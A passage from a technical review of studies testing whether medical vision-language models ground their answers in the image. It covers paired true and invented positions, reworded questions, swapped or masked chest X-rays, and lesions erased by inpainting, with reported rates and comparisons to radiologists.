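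The researchers also varied β, the weight on the outlined region. With no extra weight (β = 1), the F1 score for yes-or-no questions on VinDr-CXR was 0.698, and it peaked at 0.728 with β = 3. Halving the region's weight lowered the score only slightly, to 0.694. If the answers had depended mainly on attention to the outlined region, halving its weight should have lowered the score more.

*QCAP-VQA* (2026) measures more directly whether attention follows the question. It takes two questions about different structures in the same SLAKE image and computes whether attention shifts toward each structure when the question names it. A model that always attends to the middle of the image therefore gets no credit. The test covers only 90 questions on 49 images, and attention may not show what determined the answer.

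### True and invented positions

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule that removes the advantage of always saying no. Its test, ProbMed, has 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and pairs each true question with an invented one. For a brain scan with a lesion in the right temporal lobe, one question places the lesion there and the other places it in the right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. A model gets credit only if it answers yes to the true question and no to the invented one.

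ProbMed's scoring rule is stricter than HEAL-MedVQA's. Suppose a model correctly answers yes to 60 of 100 true questions, and for 45 of those 60 it also correctly answers no to the paired invented question. Its HEAL-MedVQA score would be 45/60, or 75%, because the 40 true questions it missed are excluded. Its ProbMed score would be 45/100, or 45%.

On position questions, GPT-4o scored 24.06%, GPT-4V 22.40%, Gemini Pro 18.44% and LLaVA-Med-v1.5 11.65%. Yan and colleagues give 36.48% as the score for random choice. Random guesses would get both questions in a pair right only 25% of the time, so the higher figure presumably reflects unpaired questions. None of the models did better than guessing by either figure.

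A model that answers yes to both questions in every pair scores 0%, although half of its answers are correct, so a score below chance does not mean that the model knows the position and gets it backwards. Wrongly answering yes was common. Among images on which Gemini Pro had passed the easier questions, such as which organ the scan shows, 77% of its position errors came from accepting the invented position. Across all question types, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.3% when each answer counted separately and 55.6% when both answers in a pair had to be right.

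The invented positions are random, so some could be correct by chance. That can't explain much of the result, because two medical experts checked 1,090 question-answer pairs and judged 97.8% correct. The models' age is a bigger limitation.

Describing the image before answering raised LLaVA-Med-v1.5's overall score from 40.2% to 54.6% but lowered GPT-4o's by 3.6 points. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy in Wu and colleagues' SLAKE experiment, so it is not a reliable fix.

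### The same question in other words

A model can also fail by changing its answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. A clinician who gets a yes for the left lower lobe and a no for the right can't conclude much if a different phrasing would have reversed one of those answers.

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, with their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. The test used 400 images, 100 each of brain tumors, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer tissue. Each model answered 12 versions of the question about each image, for a total of 19,200 responses.

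Of the 100 films used for pneumonia, 50 showed the disease. MedGemma classified 56% of the films correctly when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% when they came in the opposite order, although the films and the meaning of the question were the same. The F1 scores show that it identified 6 of the 50 pneumonia films with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false alarms in either case.

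LLaVA-Med's answers in the pneumonia results reversed completely between phrasings, although its accuracy was 50% for all six. It chose "no pneumonia" for every film when given lettered options, and said yes for every film when asked whether pneumonia was present. Both sets of answers gave the same accuracy because half the films showed pneumonia.

When asked only whether the image contained pneumonia, Gemma was right on just 15% of the films, because it gave no usable answer for 84% of them. Adding a list of signs to consider cut the share of unusable answers to 45%. Removing the instruction to answer in one word, a simple scope constraint, raised that share across all four diseases from 1% to 38% for MedGemma and from 0% to 72% for LLaVA.

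Some of these phrasings are not equivalent in ordinary use. "Is this image abnormal?" and "Does this image contain pneumonia?" have the same answer here only because the films without pneumonia had no other finding. The reversed options give the cleanest comparison.

*PSF-Med* tests rewording on a larger scale, with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote several rewordings of each question, and another model discarded any that could have a different answer from the original question on some X-ray. This left 92,856 rewordings. The rate at which rewording flipped a model's answer between yes and no ranged from 3% to 37%, depending on the model and the dataset.

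Replacing a medical term with a synonym caused the fewest flips (6% to 8%), and changing the sentence structure caused more (10% to 15%). Small changes in how the question framed the finding caused the most (25% to 35%), though a clinician would hardly notice the difference between, for example, "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?"

Some of the synonyms are inexact. *PSF-Med* treats "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as equivalent, but a blocked airway can also collapse part of a lung without any air outside the lung. Words for regions would need the same care, since "left lower lobe" and "left lower zone" are different parts of a chest film, and a model that gave a different answer for each might be right both times.

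*Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) found that training on more varied questions made medical models only marginally more robust to changed questions.

### Steady answers that ignore the film

A model can be perfectly consistent by always giving the same answer. Saillab, a research group at the University of New Haven, maintains the PSF-Med leaderboard, where LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 0.8% of the Spanish rewordings. LLaVA-Rad had said yes to more than 98% of the original questions, so the group left that result out of its average.

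*PSF-Med* also replaced the films with a blank gray image. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B flipped its answer on 9.4% when the wording changed, and it gave the same answer without the film 85.0% of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2% and kept its answer without the film 66.4% of the time. The paper suggests a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but the support for this is weak. CheXagent flipped most often, at 28.1%, yet kept 71.2% of its answers without the film, more than MedGemma-4B did. In the paper's main results, MedGemma-4B also flips less often than MedGemma-27B on the same collection.

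The leaderboard's August 2026 update tested newer general-purpose models on the 500 hardest questions from each dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how these models handle ordinary questions. The flip rates count each rewording separately, so they are lower than the share of questions with at least one flip. If each of four rewordings had an independent 5% chance of a flip, about 19% of questions would have at least one.

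In the data behind the leaderboard, saillab (2026) also compares answers with and without the X-ray. The table shows the results for MIMIC-CXR. An answer is steady if no rewording of the question changed it.

| Model | Rewordings that flipped the answer | Steady answers unchanged without the film | Accuracy with the film | Accuracy without the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 6.9% | 53.3% | 67.2% | 43.3% |
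| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9% | 36.7% | 70.6% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3% | 78.2% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 55.0% |

With adaptive thinking, Claude Opus 5 had the same accuracy with and without the film. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to depend on the film much more, but part of the difference comes from its tendency to answer no when the film is missing. It said yes to 72% of the questions with the film and to 17% without it.

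*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also tests the models with another patient's film, which avoids that problem. With the wrong film, accuracy fell by 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6 points for Claude Opus 5 with adaptive thinking. Both models therefore used the film to some extent, and the gap between them is much smaller than the table suggests.

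A low flip rate can be misleading. On the Vietnamese films, GPT-5-mini changed its answer on only 5.1% of the rewordings, one of the best results among the models tested. But it answered yes to only 4.2% of the 500 questions, and the correct answer to all of them was yes. HEAL-MedVQA's flip scores would favor a model that answers no this often.

### Making the wording matter less

*PSF-Med* traced some of MedGemma-4B's flips to how formally the question was worded. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. One feature was strongly active for formal questions and weakly active for casual ones. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", which refer to the same finding. When this feature was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

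Removing that feature's contribution restored the original answer in 23 of 158 cases where a rewording had flipped it, so the feature is one cause among several. Switching it off for every question reduced the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off a random feature had no effect.

A simpler remedy, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to use software to rewrite every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model receives it. This lowered the flip rate to 12.4% and accuracy to 77.6%. Both measures together lowered the flip rate to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 76.1%.

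That fixed form has no place for a region, however, so it would do harm if the question were about one lobe. "Is there consolidation in the left lower lobe?" would become a question about the whole film. The model could answer that question consistently and correctly while the clinician took the answer to be about the lobe. A template for such questions needs a second slot for the region, and *PSF-Med* did not test one.

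## Swapping and covering parts of chest radiographs

A model that gives the same answer through every rewording of a question may be relying on the film, or it may give that answer whatever the film shows. Changing the film while keeping the question fixed can distinguish these cases. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia et al., 2026) audited eight systems this way. Its latest version replaced the results of an earlier one, which some online summaries still report. The earlier version's June abstract described nine systems and put a text-only model within 5.7 points of the best model with image access.

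The audit uses 2,548 yes-or-no questions about frontal chest X-rays of 1,608 patients in MIMIC-CXR. For 452 of them, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the correct answer is always yes. Another 1,400 ask whether a disease, a medical device or any acute abnormality is present, and the answer is yes for 650 of these. The other 696 quote a sentence from a radiology report, usually with a deliberate error such as a wrong location, and ask whether it matches the X-ray.

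Five of the eight systems take both image and text: the general-purpose models Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. DeepSeek-R1-7B and MedGemma-27B are text-only controls; MedGemma-27B can read images but received none. The eighth system is a vision-only reference that joins the image encoder RAD-DINO to a simple classifier for each finding and doesn't use the wording of the question. All eight have downloadable weights, so the results don't cover the leading closed models.

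### A high score without the film

The text-only MedGemma-27B answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without images, while LLaVA-Med scored 47.9% and Mistral 46.6% with them. For 251 of the questions about report sentences, MedGemma-27B returned a request for the image instead of an answer. Counting these refusals as errors lowers its score to 49.8%, still above the other two.

On the 452 questions about boxed findings, the model scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4. Every correct answer in this group was yes, and the model had said yes to 92.6% of all the questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions whose correct answers were a mix of yes and no, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, about chance.

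The researchers therefore also compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that require the film. Balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma-4, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL and 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5, compared with 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma-27B. The film helped the first three models, but the best gained only about ten points.

On the report sentences, Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL beat the text-only model by about 29 points in plain accuracy but by less than one point in balanced accuracy. Most of the sentences contained an error, so a model that tends to answer "no" would get high plain accuracy even if it made little use of the film.

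### Another patient's film

For the 1,852 questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the original film with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stays the same. If the question is about pneumothorax and the original film shows one, so does the replacement. In an opposite-label swap, the replacement would show no pneumothorax, and the correct answer would change from yes to no.

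Qwen3-VL changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label reversed. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the finding, because two patients' films also differ in body shape, exposure and the tubes and wires they show. The same-label swap gives an estimate of how many. Qwen3-VL changed 25.7% of its correct answers in that swap, although none of them should have changed. The audit's swap premium is the difference:

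premium = 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points

A model that always says yes has a premium of 0 because its answers don't change in either swap. A model that answers at random also has a premium of 0 because it changes about half its answers in each swap. A perfect model would have a premium of 100.

By the same figures, Qwen3-VL was right on 74.3% of the same-label replacements, where it should have kept its answer, and on 48.4% of the opposite-label ones, where it should have changed it. Its average accuracy on the new films was about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

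The swaps sorted the eight systems into three groups. LLaVA-Med received every film but did not use the images, and neither swap changed any of its correct answers. The two text-only controls are in the same group because they receive no images. Mistral, the largest model in the audit, was unstable. It changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the swap reversed the label and almost as many when the label stayed the same. The difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

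Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL, MedGemma-1.5 and the vision-only reference used the image, with premiums from 22.7 to 41.8 points. But for 40% to 52% of the questions they answered correctly, they gave the same answer when shown the radiograph of a patient in whom the opposite was true. The models fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about radiographs from CheXpert, a Stanford collection.

A positive premium shows that something in the image influenced the answer, but that something may not be the disease. The replacement films match the originals only on the label for one finding and may differ in other ways, so a model that relied on the chest-drain shortcut could still have a high premium. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a replacement image that software selects for its resemblance to the original, which should reduce these differences. Neither kind of swap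 shows which part of the film the model used.

### Covering the marked region

To test location, the researchers reused the 452 questions with boxes. They covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed from yes to no. Because any black rectangle might disturb a model, they also placed one of the same size elsewhere on the film as a control. One version of the control covered the corner farthest from the box, and another covered matching anatomy where possible.

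| System | Answers changed, box covered | Answers changed, far corner covered | Answers changed, matched area covered | Premium over corner | Premium over matched area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
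| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For MedGemma-1.5, covering the box changed 33.5% of the correct answers and covering the corner changed 5.6%. The difference of 27.9 points is the part that depends on the marked region rather than on the presence of a black rectangle. (A few premiums in the table differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding and missing answers.)

Covering a corner is an easy control because the corner often shows a shoulder, part of the abdomen or empty background, and hiding these removes no information needed for the task. For the matched control, the researchers reflected the box across the midline, so a mask over the left lower lung moved to the right lower lung, where it hid about as much lung and rib. If the reflected mask overlapped the original box, as it would for the heart, they moved it to a nearby spot that didn't overlap.

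Covering the same part of the other lung, as a matched control, changed 15.3% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, nearly three times as many as covering a corner of the image. The share of changed answers was 18.2 percentage points higher when the rectangle covered the finding than when it covered the matched area. For Qwen3-VL, the difference was only 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.0). Both differences were smaller than when the corner was the control.

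But the reflected rectangle can also hide real evidence, because pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) usually affects both sides. In the edema cases, the matched control changed between a third and more than half of the correct answers of the three VLMs that use the image. Subtracting those changes understates how much the models depend on the disease, so the matched premium is the better guide for one-sided pneumonia but probably too strict for edema.

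### Answers that survive the mask

Even for MedGemma-1.5, two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same when the finding was covered. These should not all be counted as answers from habit, because the vision-only reference had the highest swap premium, 41.8 points, yet covering the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It clearly used the film but could usually answer correctly without the part inside the box.

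In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding was still visible because the radiologist had drawn two or more boxes for it and the mask covered only one. These uncovered boxes can't be the main reason answers stayed the same. Among cases with a single box, the share of changed answers rose from 29.8% to 37.6% for Gemma-4, but it barely changed for MedGemma-1.5 and fell to 13.3% for Qwen3-VL.

The boxes are a bigger problem. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. Both accepted all 15 boxes around enlarged hearts, but each accepted only 4 of the 15 for consolidation and at most one of the 15 for edema. A disease that spreads through both lungs does not fit in a rectangular box, so much of it remains visible when the box is blacked out.

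This makes the results for individual findings hard to compare. Covering the box changed 53.1% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers about pneumonia, 46.2% of Gemma-4's and 34.5% of Qwen3-VL's. For lung opacity, a broad term for any abnormally white area in the lung, it changed 4% or less of the correct answers from every system that used the image.

The swaps help to interpret some of the low figures. Covering atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, changed none of the correct answers in three of the four image-using systems, and swaps that reversed the label changed fewer than 6% in three of the four. These systems apparently answer yes for atelectasis whatever the film shows. For consolidation, Gemma-4 changed only 9.2% of its correct answers when the box was black, but at least two thirds when a swap reversed the label. It was using the film, and the box often missed the area that mattered.

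Enlarged hearts should give the cleanest result because their boxes are accurate. The mask changed 48.0% of Gemma-4's correct answers about them but only 3.0% of Qwen3-VL's. However, a rectangle that fits over an enlarged heart is as wide as the heart, so its outline may still reveal the enlargement.

The direction of the X-ray beam also seemed to matter. Covering the box changed 72.1% of Gemma-4's correct answers on back-to-front films, the usual view for patients who can stand, but only 21.0% on front-to-back films, which mostly come from portable machines and sicker patients. The other image-using systems showed smaller differences in the same direction, but none were statistically significant. The comparison did not adjust for enlarged hearts, which made up 30% of the cases in one view and 20% in the other, so it is too early to conclude that the models make less use of films of sicker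 patients.

A black rectangle can also make a model look more dependent on a region than it is. Nothing in a real patient looks like one, so the model may change its answer because the image has become strange. The two controls measure this effect only roughly, since the same rectangle may be more disruptive in the middle of a lung than at the edge of the picture. Filling the region with healthy-looking tissue avoids the black shape but has its own difficulties. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a changed response after disrupting a region as one cue among several, none of them definitive, which seems right.

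Image size matters too. The main runs used images of only 224 by 224 pixels. In a repeat with 100 cases at 512 by 512, the mask's effect on MedGemma-1.5 was 13.3 points smaller among the cases the model got right at both sizes, while the effect on Qwen3-VL did not change. A hospital that runs a model at full resolution may therefore get different figures.

More fundamentally, the audit does not test region constraints. Its questions are about whether a finding is present anywhere on the film, so a model that relies on evidence outside the box has not violated an instruction. A test of region constraints could, for example, ask about the left lower lobe and then cover a consolidation in the right lung, which should not change the answer. The audit also leaves out report writing, the main clinical use of these systems. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark of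 visual shortcuts in that task.

### Radiologists under the same masks

Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists, with eight and ten years of experience, read masked films from 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. They were instructed to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle covered the part they needed.

When the finding was covered, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three VLMs that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. By this measure, the second radiologist depended on the marked region less than the models did, probably because an experienced reader can infer a good deal from the rest of the image. For example, a large collection of fluid may push the heart to one side.

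Half of the positive films had an accurate box. On these, the two radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers, and the same three models changed 18.9% to 35.9%. The radiologists differed too much for their results to serve as a target for models. The radiologist who changed 62.2% also judged the boxes, which may have favored boxes that matched that radiologist's way of reading films.

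The radiologists provide a standard for accuracy. They were right in 86.0% and 82.0% of the 200 cases, and the eight systems in 50.0% to 73.0%. The systems that used the images gave false positives on 40% to 49% of the films without the finding, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. The radiologists saw larger images than the systems did, so part of the gap may come from resolution.

A third radiologist joined the other two to read 80 films that all showed the finding, and the three scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered yes, and the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8% without the images. The June abstract's statement that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist probably came from a comparison like this. On the balanced set, MedGemma-27B scored 32 to 36 points below the first two radiologists.

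### Confidence and firmness

All four image-using systems were less confident in correct answers that depended on the boxed region than in those that didn't, so high confidence would not help a hospital pick out the answers that rest on the right region. The audit measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to the answer it chose. Among correct answers about boxed findings, MedGemma-1.5's average confidence was 95.0% for those that changed under the mask and 99.7% for those that didn't. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%.

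This is partly arithmetic, because a model switches from yes to no when the probability of yes drops below about 50%, and it takes a smaller disturbance to flip an answer at 82% than one at 99%. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that looking at the region makes a model less certain, but it does rule out high confidence as a sign that the model looked there. The text-only MedGemma-27B, which had no film, averaged 92.6% confidence in its correct answers about boxed findings.

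A model's confidence can rise when the image is blanked or removed. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer was 57 with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or none, while its confidence in the correct answer fell to 10 or less. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) proposes a more useful test, which swaps in another real image and checks whether confidence falls when the swap turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The paper's method, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged and estimates confidence separately, partly from how well the image supports the answer. Its estimates matched correctness better than the confidence the model stated in words.

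A clinician could also dispute a model's answer and see whether the model changes it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 image-based questions from the Italian state examination for physicians. A leading VLM answered each question both with the real image and with a white placeholder of the same size, and the researchers then disputed its answer.

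When asked only whether it was sure, the model dropped 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the placeholder. When falsely told that three specialists had agreed on a different answer, it dropped 94.4% and 98.1%. Answers given without an image were no easier to overturn by simple doubt, and at most slightly easier to overturn by false consensus. The sample is small, and the model dropped nearly every answer after the second challenge, which left little room for a difference to appear. But a second model, which gave in much less often, showed almost the same rates with and without the image (34.2% and 36.8%).

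The challenges also led the main model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Felizzi and colleagues looked at 38 questions that the model had reliably answered correctly in earlier runs, with or without the image. After ten rounds of either challenge, 100 of its answers to these questions had changed, 99 of them from correct to wrong.

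## Erasing the lesion and asking again

Inpainting can remove a lesion from an image by replacing the pixels inside an outline with generated ones that match the surroundings, so a growth on the bowel wall becomes ordinary-looking bowel wall rather than a black rectangle. In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues used inpainting to build a test called MedScope-Bench and ran nine commercial models on it, as they report in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*.

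### Two edits of the same image

MedScope-Bench has 507 cases from public collections of chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI, colonoscopy (camera images from inside the bowel) and the CT and MRI scans in SLAKE. Experts had outlined a lesion in 219 cases, and the other 288 are lesion-free. For each lesion, the researchers widened the outline by 5 pixels and filled it with an inpainting network called LaMa. They also made a control edit, in which LaMa filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?", stayed the same for the original and edited images.

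A model that relies on the lesion should answer yes to the original image, no to the erased one and yes to the control edit. The control is needed because inpainting leaves traces. A network trained to spot them could tell control-edited images from unedited ones with an AUC of 0.826, so a VLM might also respond to the editing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in everyday photographs with a "no-op" edit, in which the editing software is told to redraw the picture but preserve its content. The control in MedScope-Bench is stricter because it uses the same tool as the erasure and also matches its shape. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also pairs original and altered images, but only one of its five subject areas is medical.

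The researchers excluded 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays and lesions that covered more than 20% of the image, so the results apply to compact lesions, not to disease spread through both lungs. Small edits also do less damage to the rest of the image. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can make the requested change and still alter another finding or move a support device.

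As in the chest X-ray audit, none of the questions names a region, so the test does not measure whether a model follows a region limit. The same edits could measure this if a tester erased one of two nodules and asked about each lung in turn.

### The evidence sensitivity gap

The models could answer the question, say that they could not decide (a referral), or ask for a better image. The researchers count a lesion as denied if the model answers "absent" or refers. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

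ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied

Suppose a model is shown 100 lesions and denies that 55 of them are present after erasure and 12 after the control edit. Its ESG is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43. A perfect model would deny all 100 after erasure and none after the control edit, for an ESG of 1. A model that always says yes denies none in either condition, so its ESG is 0. A model that says no whenever it detects editing denies all 100 in both conditions, so its ESG is also 0 (1 − 1).

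The subtraction works like the swap premium in the chest X-ray audit, but here both images come from the same patient and differ only in two small patches. The ESG does not measure how many real lesions a model misses. A model that denied 90 lesions after erasure and 47 after the control edit would also have an ESG of 0.43, despite missing nearly half of the intact lesions. The ESG should therefore be read alongside the accuracy on images that still show the lesion.

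### Nine commercial models

In the table, "lesion images" are the originals and the control edits.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
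| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The nine models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the lesion images but still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images with the lesion erased. Accuracy on the lesion images would not have shown which models did worse once the lesion was erased. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate on the lesion images and reported 58.9% of the erased lesions, while Gemini 4 Argon was 1.4 points less accurate and reported 41.1%.

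The question alone did not cause these reports. Gurram and colleagues replaced the image with uniform gray in 183 of the lesion cases. None of the nine models reported the finding, and all asked for a better image every time. When given an unedited image of a different type, such as an ultrasound instead of an MRI, they reported the finding at most 2.1% of the time. Models in some earlier studies did answer without a usable image, but the instructions here explicitly gave models the option to request a better one. A hospital that tested these nine models only with blank images would not have detected a problem.

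The models reported findings much less often on lesion-free images than on erased ones, so something in the erased images must make them more likely to answer yes. It could be the surrounding tissue, an instrument or remains of the lesion. The comparison is only rough, because the lesion-free colonoscopy images show normal landmarks rather than places where polyps were found. Some of the lesion-free labels may also be wrong, since at least seven of the nine models reported a finding on each of 26 lesion-free images.

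The researchers broke down the results by imaging type for three models, one from each company. The table gives the share of erased lesions that each model still reported, with its ESG in brackets.

| Imaging type | Erased lesions | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 83 | 31% (0.69) | 40% (0.57) | 58% (0.40) |
| Brain MRI | 36 | 47% (0.42) | 61% (0.31) | 31% (0.50) |
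| Breast ultrasound | 42 | 48% (0.40) | 62% (0.29) | 83% (0.12) |
| Chest X-ray | 41 | 49% (0.20) | 66% (−0.05) | 66% (0.15) |
| SLAKE CT and MRI | 17 | 41% (0.35) | 59% (0.24) | 47% (0.29) |

Chest X-rays gave the weakest results overall. Claude Opus 5.5 denied the finding slightly more often when the lesion was intact than when it was erased. On another 36 chest X-ray lesions, the three models had ESGs between 0.000 and 0.083. In breast ultrasound, GPT-6 Astra was right on 98% of the lesion images, but it also reported a finding on 83% of the erased images and 60% of the lesion-free ones. Much of its high accuracy there seems to come from a tendency to say yes.

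In colonoscopy images, the nine models reported an average of 26.9% of the erased polyps when asked specifically about a polyp, and 52.4% when asked only about an abnormality. The broader question is harder to score, because "yes" is correct if the image shows some other abnormality. Across all image types, the models reported 37.7% to 53.5% of erased lesions even when the question named the finding, so vague questions explain only part of the problem.

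### Warnings, examples and a closer look

The standard instructions already included the rule "Never report a finding you cannot see." They also allowed each model to enlarge a region or adjust the contrast up to three times per case. The researchers reran the three models on 150 cases to see whether other conditions would help.

A stronger warning told the models that the question might name a finding absent from the image and that reporting it would be a serious error. With this warning, the rate of reporting erased lesions fell from 54.4% to 44.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 52.9% to 47.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 41.2% to 42.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Adding four solved examples to the warning lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate to 38.2%, but Claude Opus 5.5's rose back to 52.9%. The highest reasoning setting made little difference to the rates for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, while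 GPT-6 Astra's rose to 58.8%. None of the three models had a rate below 36.8% in any condition.

With a short prompt and no zoom, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra reported more erased lesions (52.9% and 66.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 reported fewer (38.2%). This does not isolate the effect of zooming, because the short prompt also left out the instruction about unseen findings. The researchers tested zooming more directly with small models they had trained. One model learned to enlarge a region before answering and did so on all 38 polyp images in the test, up from 27. It found a few more polyps but correctly reported no polyp on only 71.1% of the polyp-free images, down from 92.1%, so enlarging a region evidently does not ensure that the answer is based on what the region shows.

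When asked to describe any abnormal findings in a subset of 36 cases, the three commercial models still mentioned the erased lesion in 38.9% to 52.8% of cases, so the yes-or-no format was not the cause either.

### What physicians saw in the erased images

These rates would mean little if LaMa had left the lesions visible, so a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 212 images without knowing which had been edited. Each specialist's reading counted for the image types in their own specialty. They judged that the finding was gone in 20 of the 36 LaMa erasures and still present in the other 16.

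Some of those 16 may be false alarms, because the radiologist also reported a finding on 5 of 29 lesion-free images. But the radiologist reported one on 13 of 29 erased images, so some erasures probably left evidence behind. Filling in the outlined lesion doesn't remove signs outside the outline, such as tissue pushed aside by a brain tumor or the dark shadow a breast mass can cast below it on ultrasound. The problem was common on chest X-rays, where the radiologist still saw the finding in 10 of 17 erasures made with LaMa or a second tool. The low chest X-ray scores may therefore overstate the models' failure.

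On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 12 of the 20, GPT-6 Astra on 11 and Gemini 4 Argon on 5. On the 16 disputed erasures, the rate was 64.6%. The rate for all 36 images was about 53%, so excluding the disputed ones lowers it by roughly 10 points. Visible remains of the lesions explain some of the reports, but probably not most. The rate was still 37.8% on the 15 images for which the specialist answered with a definite no rather than "cannot tell". On images that the specialists confirmed as lesion-free, it was 15.8%.

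The evidence is still thin because only one specialist read each type of image and only 20 erasures were accepted. The gastroenterologist is also an author of the paper. In an earlier round with two trainee physicians, the models reported the finding on 82% of the erasures in which both trainees saw it and on 26% of those in which neither did. The 26% figure comes from only ten images, and its interval of 10% to 42% did not meet the researchers' requirement of a lower limit above 20%. More radiologists are now reading the images.

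The editing tool also affects the results. With TELEA, an older method that fills a gap from its edges inward, Gemini 4 Argon's reports of erased lesions fell from 32.8% to 8.8% on 125 cases. Its ESG rose only from 0.536 to 0.560, so the model must also have denied more intact lesions or asked for more replacement images. Most of the apparent improvement therefore did not come from better use of the lesion, though it would have looked like a large gain without the control edit.

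### Training on edited images

Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images made the same way. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it first on 16,000 original, erased, control-edited, lesion-free and deliberately degraded images, then in two shorter stages. On the main test, MedScope-4B reported the finding on 9.6% of the erased images and was right on 84.9% of the lesion images. Its ESG was 0.758, compared with 0.470 for the best commercial model. On the 20 erasures the specialists accepted, it reported the finding once.

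Training on the edited images caused the gain. After the first stage of training, models trained on them averaged an ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models that weren't. A model given just as many "absent" answers, but with ordinary lesion-free images, scored only 0.215, so the gain did not come from a general tendency to answer "absent".

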